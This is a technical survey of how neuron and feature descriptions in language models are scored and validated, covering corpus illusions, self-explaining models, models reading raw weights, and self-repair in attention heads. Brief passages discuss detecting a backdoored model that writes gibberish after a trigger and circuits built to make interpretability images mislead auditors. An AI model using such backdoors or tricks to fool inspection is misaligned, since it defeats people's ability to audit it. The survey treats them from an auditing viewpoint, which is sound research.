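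Huang and colleagues' test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, so a description that fits all of a neuron's strong activations could still have low recall if it misses weak ones. Vague wording also causes some errors. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, but suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for describing neurons.

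### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced the predicted numbers with yes-or-no questions. They worked mainly with the features of sparse autoencoders, but the same tests apply to neurons.

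In detection, a scorer model uses the description to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some of the excerpt's tokens are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the feature fires on them. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 even with OpenAI's cheaper prompt, which collects all the predictions in one pass.

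The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a neuron fires on the word "the" in recipes. The description "the word 'the'" does well at fuzzing, because the scorer accepts marks on "the" and rejects marks on other words. But it fails at detection, because almost every English excerpt contains "the" and the scorer answers yes each time. The description "recipes" does well at detection but fails at fuzzing, because it doesn't indicate which tokens should be marked.

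The "don't stop" neuron is harder to score. Detection can't show that the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad using "They don't stop at stop signs", because the neuron is active in that sentence. Fuzzing can, but only if the wrong mark falls on the second "stop", which happens one time in five if the mark is placed at random on one of the five inactive words. The random negative excerpts help little because few contain "stop". EleutherAI therefore proposed drawing negatives from texts that activate similar features, which are more likely to be near misses.

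Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against 700 excerpts. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

But fuzzing may be unreliable for individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded descriptions and scored them again, expecting scores to change little if the meaning stayed the same. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For simulation, the share was 86% on Pythia-160M and 93% on a larger model, Apertus-8B, but for fuzzing it was only 24% and 27%. Fuzzing may still be useful for averages over many features, but a high fuzzing score for one feature could depend a lot on the description's wording.

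### Scoring what a neuron does

All these tests concern when a neuron fires, not what it does to the model's output.

OpenAI's ablation score is a partial solution. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. This change is divided by the change caused by replacing the activations with their average, and the result is subtracted from 1. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means that they work no better than the average. Because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

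The ablation score still starts from a description of the neuron's input. Intervention scoring, one of Paulo and colleagues' methods, tests a description of its output:

1. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature artificially changed.
2. A scorer model reads each continuation and computes the log-probability of the description.
3. The score is the log-probability after the changed text minus that after the normal text, averaged over many prompts.

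If the description "words about reputation" has a log-probability of −12 after the changed text and −15 after the normal text, that prompt contributes 3. Researchers must use the same intervention strength when comparing features, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word and make almost any feature look easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

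One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. In the layer tested, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low detection or fuzzing score can therefore mean that researchers described the text that activates a feature when they should have described its effect on the model's output.

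Huang and colleagues used activation patching to run a causal test on OpenAI's neurons. For example, they would patch a neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. They found no single neuron that could change an answer this way, so they also tested groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept, such as locations for a question about capitals.

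On most tasks, modifying groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than modifying random groups. Neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. Groups chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words had much larger effects, so the model did contain useful neurons.

### Testing the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description matches a neuron's activations. They started with a list of the inputs that fit the correct description and altered it in two ways. The missing-labels test removes half of the inputs at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the description were too broad. Any sensible score should fall in both tests, and they required a drop of more than 0.001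 for over 90% of neurons.

Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1 and two related measures passed both tests. Most of the others failed because neurons fire rarely. For example, if only one of 1,000 texts activates a neuron, and a description fits that text and one other, the description has a precision of 0.5, an F1 of 0.67 and a correlation of about 0.71. But its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on active texts and its accuracy on inactive texts, is 0.9995, because it is wrong about only one of the 999 inactive texts. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy.

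Correlation passed only when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on a uniform sample of inputs. On a mixture of half top-activating and half random inputs, it detected the extra labels for just 60% of real neurons. They also tested whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones for neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 on the uniform sample and 0.66 on the mixture. The usual simulation score has the same flaw because of the excerpts it uses, not because of its formula. Estimating the correlation over all inputs can be expensive, but *Beyond Top Activations* cut the cost about 40-fold for image models with human raters.

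The way the test is built can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for features of GPT-2 small. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in excerpts where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the inactive excerpts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. A similar rule that was not given this number scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the models.

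Mixing top and random excerpts creates another shortcut, which affects neurons directly. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Chen predicted each excerpt's true average activation for every token in it. These predictions ignore which words the neuron responds to, but they scored 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Even predicting 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 for every token in the rest scored 0.227. Part of a simulation score can therefore come from distinguishing top excerpts from random ones, without identifying where in an excerpt the neuron fires.

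These rules show how high a score can go without a description, but they don't show that the scorers relied on these shortcuts. When Chen equalized the number of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of a Llama scorer barely changed. Chen also did not find that the shortcuts had changed any published ranking. On excerpts cut at random places, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so it was using the descriptions.

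Even an accurate description may reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. For the larger models, features from the trained and random versions had similar fuzzing scores. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, so they were easy to describe correctly even though the models had learned nothing.

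### Which scores to report together

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, and the evidence supports choosing scores that fail in different ways. Precision and recall are the most informative pair for testing a claim that a neuron fires on something, provided the test texts include near misses such as "stop" without "don't". A correlation over ordinary text also shows whether the description predicts how strongly the neuron fires. Where these measurements are impractical, detection and fuzzing together are a reasonable substitute, though neither replaces testing on near misses. A claim about what the neuron does also needs an intervention score.

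Each score also needs a baseline. A shuffled description shows how well the scorer does without relevant information, and Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the description. A simulation score of 0.6 is much stronger evidence if the shuffled description gets 0.02 than if a rule that ignores the description gets 0.5. For simulation, Chen would also report separately how well the predictions track activations within each excerpt. To show that training produced something meaningful, researchers should run the same pipeline on a model with random weights.

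## When top-activating examples mislead, and what other evidence to use

Held-out text is a weak test of a description if it comes from the same corpus as the examples. A neuron might respond to recipes on web pages and to error messages in computer code. A researcher who uses only web pages to describe the neuron and score the description would miss the error messages.

### One neuron, four corpora

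Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of the language model that Google released in 2018. They ranked sentences by a neuron's activation separately in four corpora: Quora questions, question-and-answer pairs based on Wikipedia, Wikipedia text, and books. Annotators read the top sentences from each corpus and noted any shared patterns. The sentences from one corpus often shared a clear theme, but the theme changed from corpus to corpus, and the annotators found about 2.5 patterns per neuron. Someone who looked at only one corpus could have concluded that the neuron encoded one simple concept.

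The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the vectors that BERT passes between layers, not MLP units. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw the same effect for linear combinations of activations, so a direction can produce a convincing set of examples without having any special role in the model.

Their explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and each corpus covers only a small part of the space of possible sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is the second coordinate of a two-dimensional vector. In a corpus of recipes near (2, 9) and match reports near (1, 3), its top examples are all recipes. In a corpus of contracts near (−4, 7) and weather forecasts near (3, 2), they are all contracts. Recipes and contracts just happen to lie furthest along the neuron's axis in their respective corpora, and the neuron detects neither.

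The remedy is to test the neuron on several corpora and rank the examples from each one separately. Pooling them helps less, because if recipes activate the neuron at 9 and contracts at 7, the recipes would push the contracts off the list. Researchers can also write a description from one corpus and score it on another. A large drop in the score means the description holds only for the first corpus.

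### How stable is a description?

Even within one corpus, a different random sample may lead to a different description. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how much error this can cause. They studied methods for image models that compare a neuron's activations on a sample of images with each concept in a fixed list, then choose the most similar concept.

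If the measure is accuracy (how often the neuron and the concept agree on whether an image counts), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured accuracy is within r of its true value, where

r = √[ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n]

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023. The chosen concept's true accuracy is then at most 2r, or about 4.6 percentage points, below that of the best concept on the list.

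AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. It is harder to estimate for rare concepts because its bound has an extra factor of ρ(1 − ρ) in the denominator under the square root, where ρ is the concept's frequency in the sample. If ρ is 0.001, r rises to about 0.73, which is almost useless for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Bringing r back to 0.023 would take about 10 million images. Accuracy avoids this problem but, like balanced accuracy, can give a wrong concept a near-perfect score when a neuron rarely fires.

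Yan and colleagues also propose a way to measure stability that works with any of these methods:

1. Draw a new sample from the original images with replacement, so that some images appear twice and others not at all.
2. Find the neuron's best concept on this sample.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

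If "dog" wins 60 runs, "wolf" 25 and "fur" 11, the result is the set {dog, wolf, fur}. Reporting this set is more honest than reporting "dog" alone. The method guarantees a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept, but only if that concept is on the list and beats every other concept by some fixed margin. A polysemantic neuron may have no such concept.

The guarantee also assumes that the images are a random sample of the inputs that matter. Resampling one corpus can't show how a neuron behaves on another, so a neuron that looks like a recipe detector in the first corpus above would get the label "recipes" in all 100 runs. Resampling within each corpus therefore complements comparing corpora. The researcher needs more data if the label changes between resamples, but more data of the same kind won't help if the label is stable within each corpus and differs between corpora.

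### Below the strongest activations

A neuron's strongest activations may account for little of its total contribution. Suppose that in every million tokens, a neuron reaches an activation of 10 once and an activation of 2 a thousand times. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream, so the moderate activations add 2,000 times that vector in total, and the peak adds 10 times. Top-activating examples would cover 0.5% of the total. The peak may still matter more for a particular prediction, because the moderate activations might never change which token the model ranks first.

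A researcher interested in a behaviour can instead start from prompts that produce it, find the neurons that affect the output, and record how active they are. If an important neuron reaches only 2 on those prompts, examples that activate it to 2 are better evidence about its role in the behaviour than examples that activate it to 10. The description will probably be harder to write, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons less consistent in meaning below their peak activations.

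Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe even from their top-activating examples, because one description has to cover unrelated examples. *NeuronScope*, by Liu and colleagues, gives each meaning its own description. Its first draft deliberately keeps every plausible cue so that later steps can separate them. For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the split produced many near-duplicate conditions, which fell into several well-separated clusters.

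Because the later rewriting works within fixed clusters, it can't add a meaning that the draft missed, and its gains mostly stopped after five rounds. All the excerpts have high activations, so the method can separate "recipes" from "contracts" but can't discover a third meaning that appears only at moderate activation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on how varied the excerpts are. A stricter test would combine all of a neuron's descriptions into one prediction and score it on ordinary text, where the simulator isn't given the relevant meaning in advance.

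### Describing what a neuron does

Two neurons can have the same top examples and push the output in opposite directions. Describing the output requires different evidence.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) describes two ways to give the explainer evidence of a feature's effect on the model's output. The first is to multiply the feature's output vector by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores. This requires no input text, but it captures only the direct effect. The second is to amplify the feature while the model runs and record which next tokens become more likely. This includes effects through later layers, but the result depends on the prompts and the amount of amplification. Descriptions based on outputs predicted a feature's effects better than descriptions based on inputs, and combining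 both kinds of evidence worked best overall.

#### Splitting a neuron's weights

The list of promoted tokens can be as mixed as the list of top examples. ROTATE, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, is meant to separate the mixture using the weights alone. It relies on kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate a distribution. For token scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the kurtosis is the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a vector raises the scores of one token in a hundred by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the kurtosis of its scores is 98.

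Neurons with one clear meaning tend to score high. Earlier research had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that promote a single concept. Their median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and the 95th in OLMo. ROTATE therefore searches near a neuron's weight vector w for a vector v, called a channel, that minimizes

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

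The first term rewards a short, distinctive list of tokens, and the cosine keeps v close to w. After finding each channel, the method masks the tokens that stand out most in it and searches again, 50 times in all.

To test a channel's faithfulness, the researchers had a language model write 40 examples that fit the channel's description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the first set. Completeness measures how well the channels together account for the neuron's range of activations. For comparison, the researchers also split the neurons using features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They tested 100 random neurons in each layer:

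| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Best SAE method | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | Best SAE method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did best everywhere, but more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The test also looks fairly lenient, because the random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time at a significance threshold of 5%.

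Ablating a channel gives more direct evidence. If v has length 1, replacing the neuron's weight vector w with w − (w · v)v removes its response to the direction v and leaves the rest of w unchanged. For example, if w = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 4). Such ablations suppressed the matching activations and left others largely intact, which examples alone cannot show.

In head-to-head comparisons, descriptions assembled from channels won two to three times as often as either Transluce-style descriptions or descriptions that combine text examples with promoted tokens. ROTATE still depends partly on the corpus, because the explainer sees some text examples for each channel. On the input side, the researchers split only the gate vector, w₁, although the second input vector helps determine the sign of the activation.

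#### Tracing causes and effects through the model

You can't tell from a neuron's output vector what happens when an attention head carries the neuron's output to another token. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues looked for the first-layer neuron that contributed most to each next-token logit. More than half the time, that neuron was at a position before the one where the model made its prediction.

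Their pipeline, ADAG, therefore uses gradients to measure both what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output. A gradient estimates how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. A neuron's output contribution is its activation times the gradient of a logit with respect to that activation. If the activation is 4 and the logit rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the contribution is 2. The neuron's input attribution applies the same calculation to each earlier token's embedding. The method treats the model's nonlinearities as constant multipliers and ignores a neuron's effect on attention patterns, so its results are approximations that researchers need to check by intervening on the model.

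ADAG groups neurons only if they are similar on both the input and output sides. When Arora and colleagues instead ran k-means, a standard clustering method, on both kinds of data combined, 14.4% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 0.1% using ADAG's method.

They then compared ADAG's descriptions with human labels on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The average correlation for inputs was 0.77 for ADAG's descriptions and 0.78 for the human labels. For outputs, it was 0.81 for ADAG and 0.65 for the human labels. ADAG had an advantage because it generated several candidates and kept the one with the highest score. It still did worse than the human label on the inputs of a group that makes the model output "Austin" (0.44 compared with 0.67).

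### How much people learn from examples

Most of these tests use a language model to judge descriptions. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) instead tested whether people learn anything from the examples themselves. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and were asked which would activate a unit of an image classifier more. Guessing would be right half the time.

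Participants who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, presumably because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background. Participants who saw strongly activating photographs from the data set were right 66% to 67% of the time, which closes less than a fifth of the gap between 60% and perfect prediction. With synthetic images optimized to activate the unit as much as possible, accuracy was 68%. The study covered only images, so these percentages may not hold for text, but it shows that examples can help only a little even when they seem easy to understand.

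Someone who controls the network can also make such images misleading on purpose. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built small circuits into image networks that made the synthetic image for a unit show an arbitrary pattern, unrelated to how the unit behaves on natural images. This works because synthetic images differ enough from photographs for a network to process them differently. Top-activating text is real text, so the same circuit wouldn't work on it. But a developer could in principle make a neuron respond very strongly to a phrase that occurs only 20 times in the corpus, and that phrase would fill a list of the top 20 examples. Checking moderate activations and ablating the neuron would probably expose this.

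### Models that explain their own features

A model trained to explain features can describe one without seeing its top-activating examples. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to describe directions in its own residual stream. They inserted a sparse autoencoder feature's vector into the prompt in place of a word's embedding, and trained the model to output the feature's Neuronpedia description.

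A language model then rated how closely the new descriptions matched the Neuronpedia ones for 1,550 features that were not in the explainer's training data. The fine-tuned Llama scored 76 out of 100. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and Llama without fine-tuning scored 40. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain the same Llama features, scored 70.

Li and colleagues interpret this as "privileged access", meaning that a model explains itself better than another model can. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model, did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 64 to 74 when they first trained a mapping between its activations and those of the smaller model. Similar internal representations may therefore be enough to explain the result, without any introspection.

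Extending the method takes little training data. With 0.8% of the training features, the explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. However, it is trained on descriptions generated by other pipelines, so it will probably reproduce their systematic errors, including those caused by the corpus. It also hasn't been shown to work for MLP neurons. In early trials, the explainers performed poorly on vectors from parts of the model other than the residual stream.

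Some of these self-descriptions are easy to check. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict how activation patching would change its own answers, and anyone can test those predictions by running the patch. The model's full prediction was right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama and 5% for Qwen without this training. Li and colleagues consider the explanations a complement to such experiments and say that high-stakes uses need more rigorous checks.

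### Reading raw weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general-purpose model needs special training to interpret a network. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text, with no tools. Astra identified the game, with 99% confidence, as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. The post also describes Astra writing and editing networks. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) notes that some of the results rest on only three or four correct answers, although the team released its full logs.

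A group at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the reading test within days (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts, three for each of four networks. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, Astra's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using the weights.

Astra read mostly the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. A person can see much the same layout in a simple heatmap. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games to see how much further Astra could get. One game was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier network with less training had used only six of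 the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the weights of image classifiers. Ahmed reordered one network's outputs, moving the CIFAR-10 vehicle classes from their standard positions (0, 1, 8 and 9) to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly grouped the new positions but named the classes according to the standard order, so every name was wrong. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on animal photos. Claude had found real structure in the weights but filled in the meaning from data sets it knew. A person might make the same mistake with a handful of top-activating examples.

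Writing an interpretation as a program allows a much stricter test. Goworek and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra translate a Breakout-playing network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. No description of a neuron in a trained language model matches the neuron's behavior nearly this well. But Astra had written the Breakout network itself, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero, whereas ordinary training makes nearly all weights non-zero. The result shows that models can recover a simple program from weights that contain one.

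Trained language models are much harder for Astra. The same group gave it two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poisoning lasted throughout training. When the group added the poison afterwards, Astra picked correctly in 7 of 10 attempts, which could easily be luck. It never found the trigger or the behaviour. In an audit, this would be a reason to look more closely at a model, but the auditors would still need to run the model.

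The most striking edit in the original post also needs a narrower description than its headline gives. Takehi and colleagues report that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra did this by writing Python programs, not just by reading the numbers. Barry (2026) shows in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that the original Qwen got stuck repeating itself and hit the length limit on 93% of the problems, while the edited model did so on 33%. Astra had found a direction in which the residual stream shifts during these loops and altered two layers to push it the other way.

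Astra's search had taken about eight hours. Barry then replaced most of it with a standard optimization method that took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra couldn't meaningfully improve the mathematics. Both results support the view that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found similar limits across 42 tasks. Current agents can read small networks and write working control policies, but they cannot yet patch language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one.

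## Ablating an attention head and measuring self-repair

A description that predicts a component's activations well still doesn't show what the component contributes to the model's answer. The usual test for an attention head is to ablate it and measure how much worse the model does. Because of self-repair, the drop in performance can understate the head's importance. To detect this, researchers also have to measure the head's direct effect.

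### The procedure

1. Choose a set of prompts and a metric. On ordinary text, the metric is usually the logit of the correct next token. On a task with two candidate answers, it is usually the difference between their logits.
2. Run the model normally. Record the metric and the head's direct effect on it.
3. Run the model on the same prompt again with the head ablated, and let everything after it recompute.
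4. Record the new metric and the direct effect of the replacement output.
5. Subtract one change from the other.

Rushing and Nanda write the last step as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the ablated logit minus the original one, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If nothing after the head responded to the ablation, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be zero.

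Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, and a researcher resample-ablates it. The replacement output has a direct effect close to zero on average, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The rest of the model has restored 0.3 of the 0.5 that the head added.

Other results are possible:

| Original direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
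|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Repair overshoots, and the model does better without the head |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components do worse without the head |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a head that lowered the logit |

The last two rows have the same self-repair but opposite meanings, so self-repair is hard to interpret without the direct effect. It is also a net value, so if one later head adds 0.3 less because it relied on the ablated head and another adds 0.3 more, self-repair is zero even though both heads have changed.

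The method works best for heads whose output directly promotes the answer. A head that only passes information to later heads has a direct effect near zero, so any damage from removing it appears in the formula as negative self-repair.

### How researchers found the backup heads

Researchers first observed self-repair in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how the model completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI).

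The metric was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of examples.

To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This removed information about which names are in the sentence and which one occurs twice, but kept information about its grammar.

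They measured direct effects with a technique called path patching. They inserted a head's output from a three-name sentence into the original run and held all the other heads' outputs fixed, so that the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLP layers. (Rushing and Nanda's definition leaves out the route through MLP layers.) Then they worked backwards from the logits to find which heads influenced the ones they had already identified. The resulting circuit has 26 heads of seven types:

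| Type | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
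| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. Wang and colleagues checked that these heads copy names by applying each head's weights to the vectors of many different names. The input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In the reverse test, the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, strongly lowered the logit of whatever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

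The circuit seemed to contain several copies of each type of head, so the team ablated all three name movers at once to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When the team repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had barely mattered before were now the main contributors to the logit difference. The negative name movers now reduced it less, and head 10.7 increased it.

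Wang and colleagues named eight of the newly important heads backup name movers. They chose heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". "Backup name mover" is therefore a label for heads that passed a threshold after one particular ablation, and these heads don't all work in the same way. They are also active on other text. Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads moving names in a model with nothing ablated.

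### Where the lost contribution reappears

In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference before and after the name movers are gone. They used zero ablation and four samples of 96 prompts:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
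| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of the name movers' contribution. The logit difference fell by 11%, compared with 5% in the original study. The results should differ somewhat, because the two studies used different ablations and Gong and colleagues built all their main prompts from one sentence template, while Wang and colleagues used 15.

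The eight backup heads provide slightly less than half of the increase in the table, although the usual account is that they take over from the name movers. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers. At least some of the repair comes from heads that stop pushing against the correct answer.

No single backup head replaces a name mover either. Head 10.6 is typical. In the intact model, it already attends to the correct name with an attention weight of 0.29 but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the ablation, it adds 0.21.

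The backups also respond gradually. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one at a time and, at each stage, measured the average damage from also ablating one backup. The damage rose from 0.05 with all the name movers present to 0.06, 0.08 and finally 0.10 with none left.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were a product of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might make it better at working with parts missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The model, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, had 32 layers and was about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small.

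They used all 1,209 prompts in Counterfact, a data set of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. For each prompt, they ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output at the last token with its output on another prompt from the data set. Single replacements gave noisy results, but averaging over 15 brought the ablated layer's direct effect close to zero.

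McGrath and colleagues expected that ablating a layer would harm the model's predictions at least as much as losing the layer's direct effect alone, since ablation might also remove information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, the harm was smaller.

To find out why, they compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also contributed by lowering it less after the ablation.

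At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer there directly adds 2 to the top token's logit, removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.6. Compensation was also very predictable at some depths. At layer 23, a straight line relating the ablated layer's direct effect to the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance. But compensation was still incomplete for every ablated layer after the 13th, where the slope of the line showed that the later layers made up for less than the full loss.

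The pattern was different in the early and last layers. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but removing them did a lot of damage because later layers depend heavily on their output. The last layers had few layers after them to compensate for their removal.

Removing an entire layer is drastic, though, because it disables many heads with different functions at once. The experiment also covered only factual recall.

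### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether removing a single head on ordinary text also leads to self-repair. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, its training dataset, and resample-ablated each head in turn. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less on average than the head's direct effect. This was true even in the last layer, where there are no later heads or MLPs and only the final normalization could compensate.

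The same pattern appeared in other models, including smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. This comparison covered only the 2% of tokens (20,000 out of a million) on which each head had its highest direct effect. A head does little on most tokens, so an average over all of them would be mostly noise. On the selected tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount differed widely between heads in the same layer. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still lowered the logit a little.

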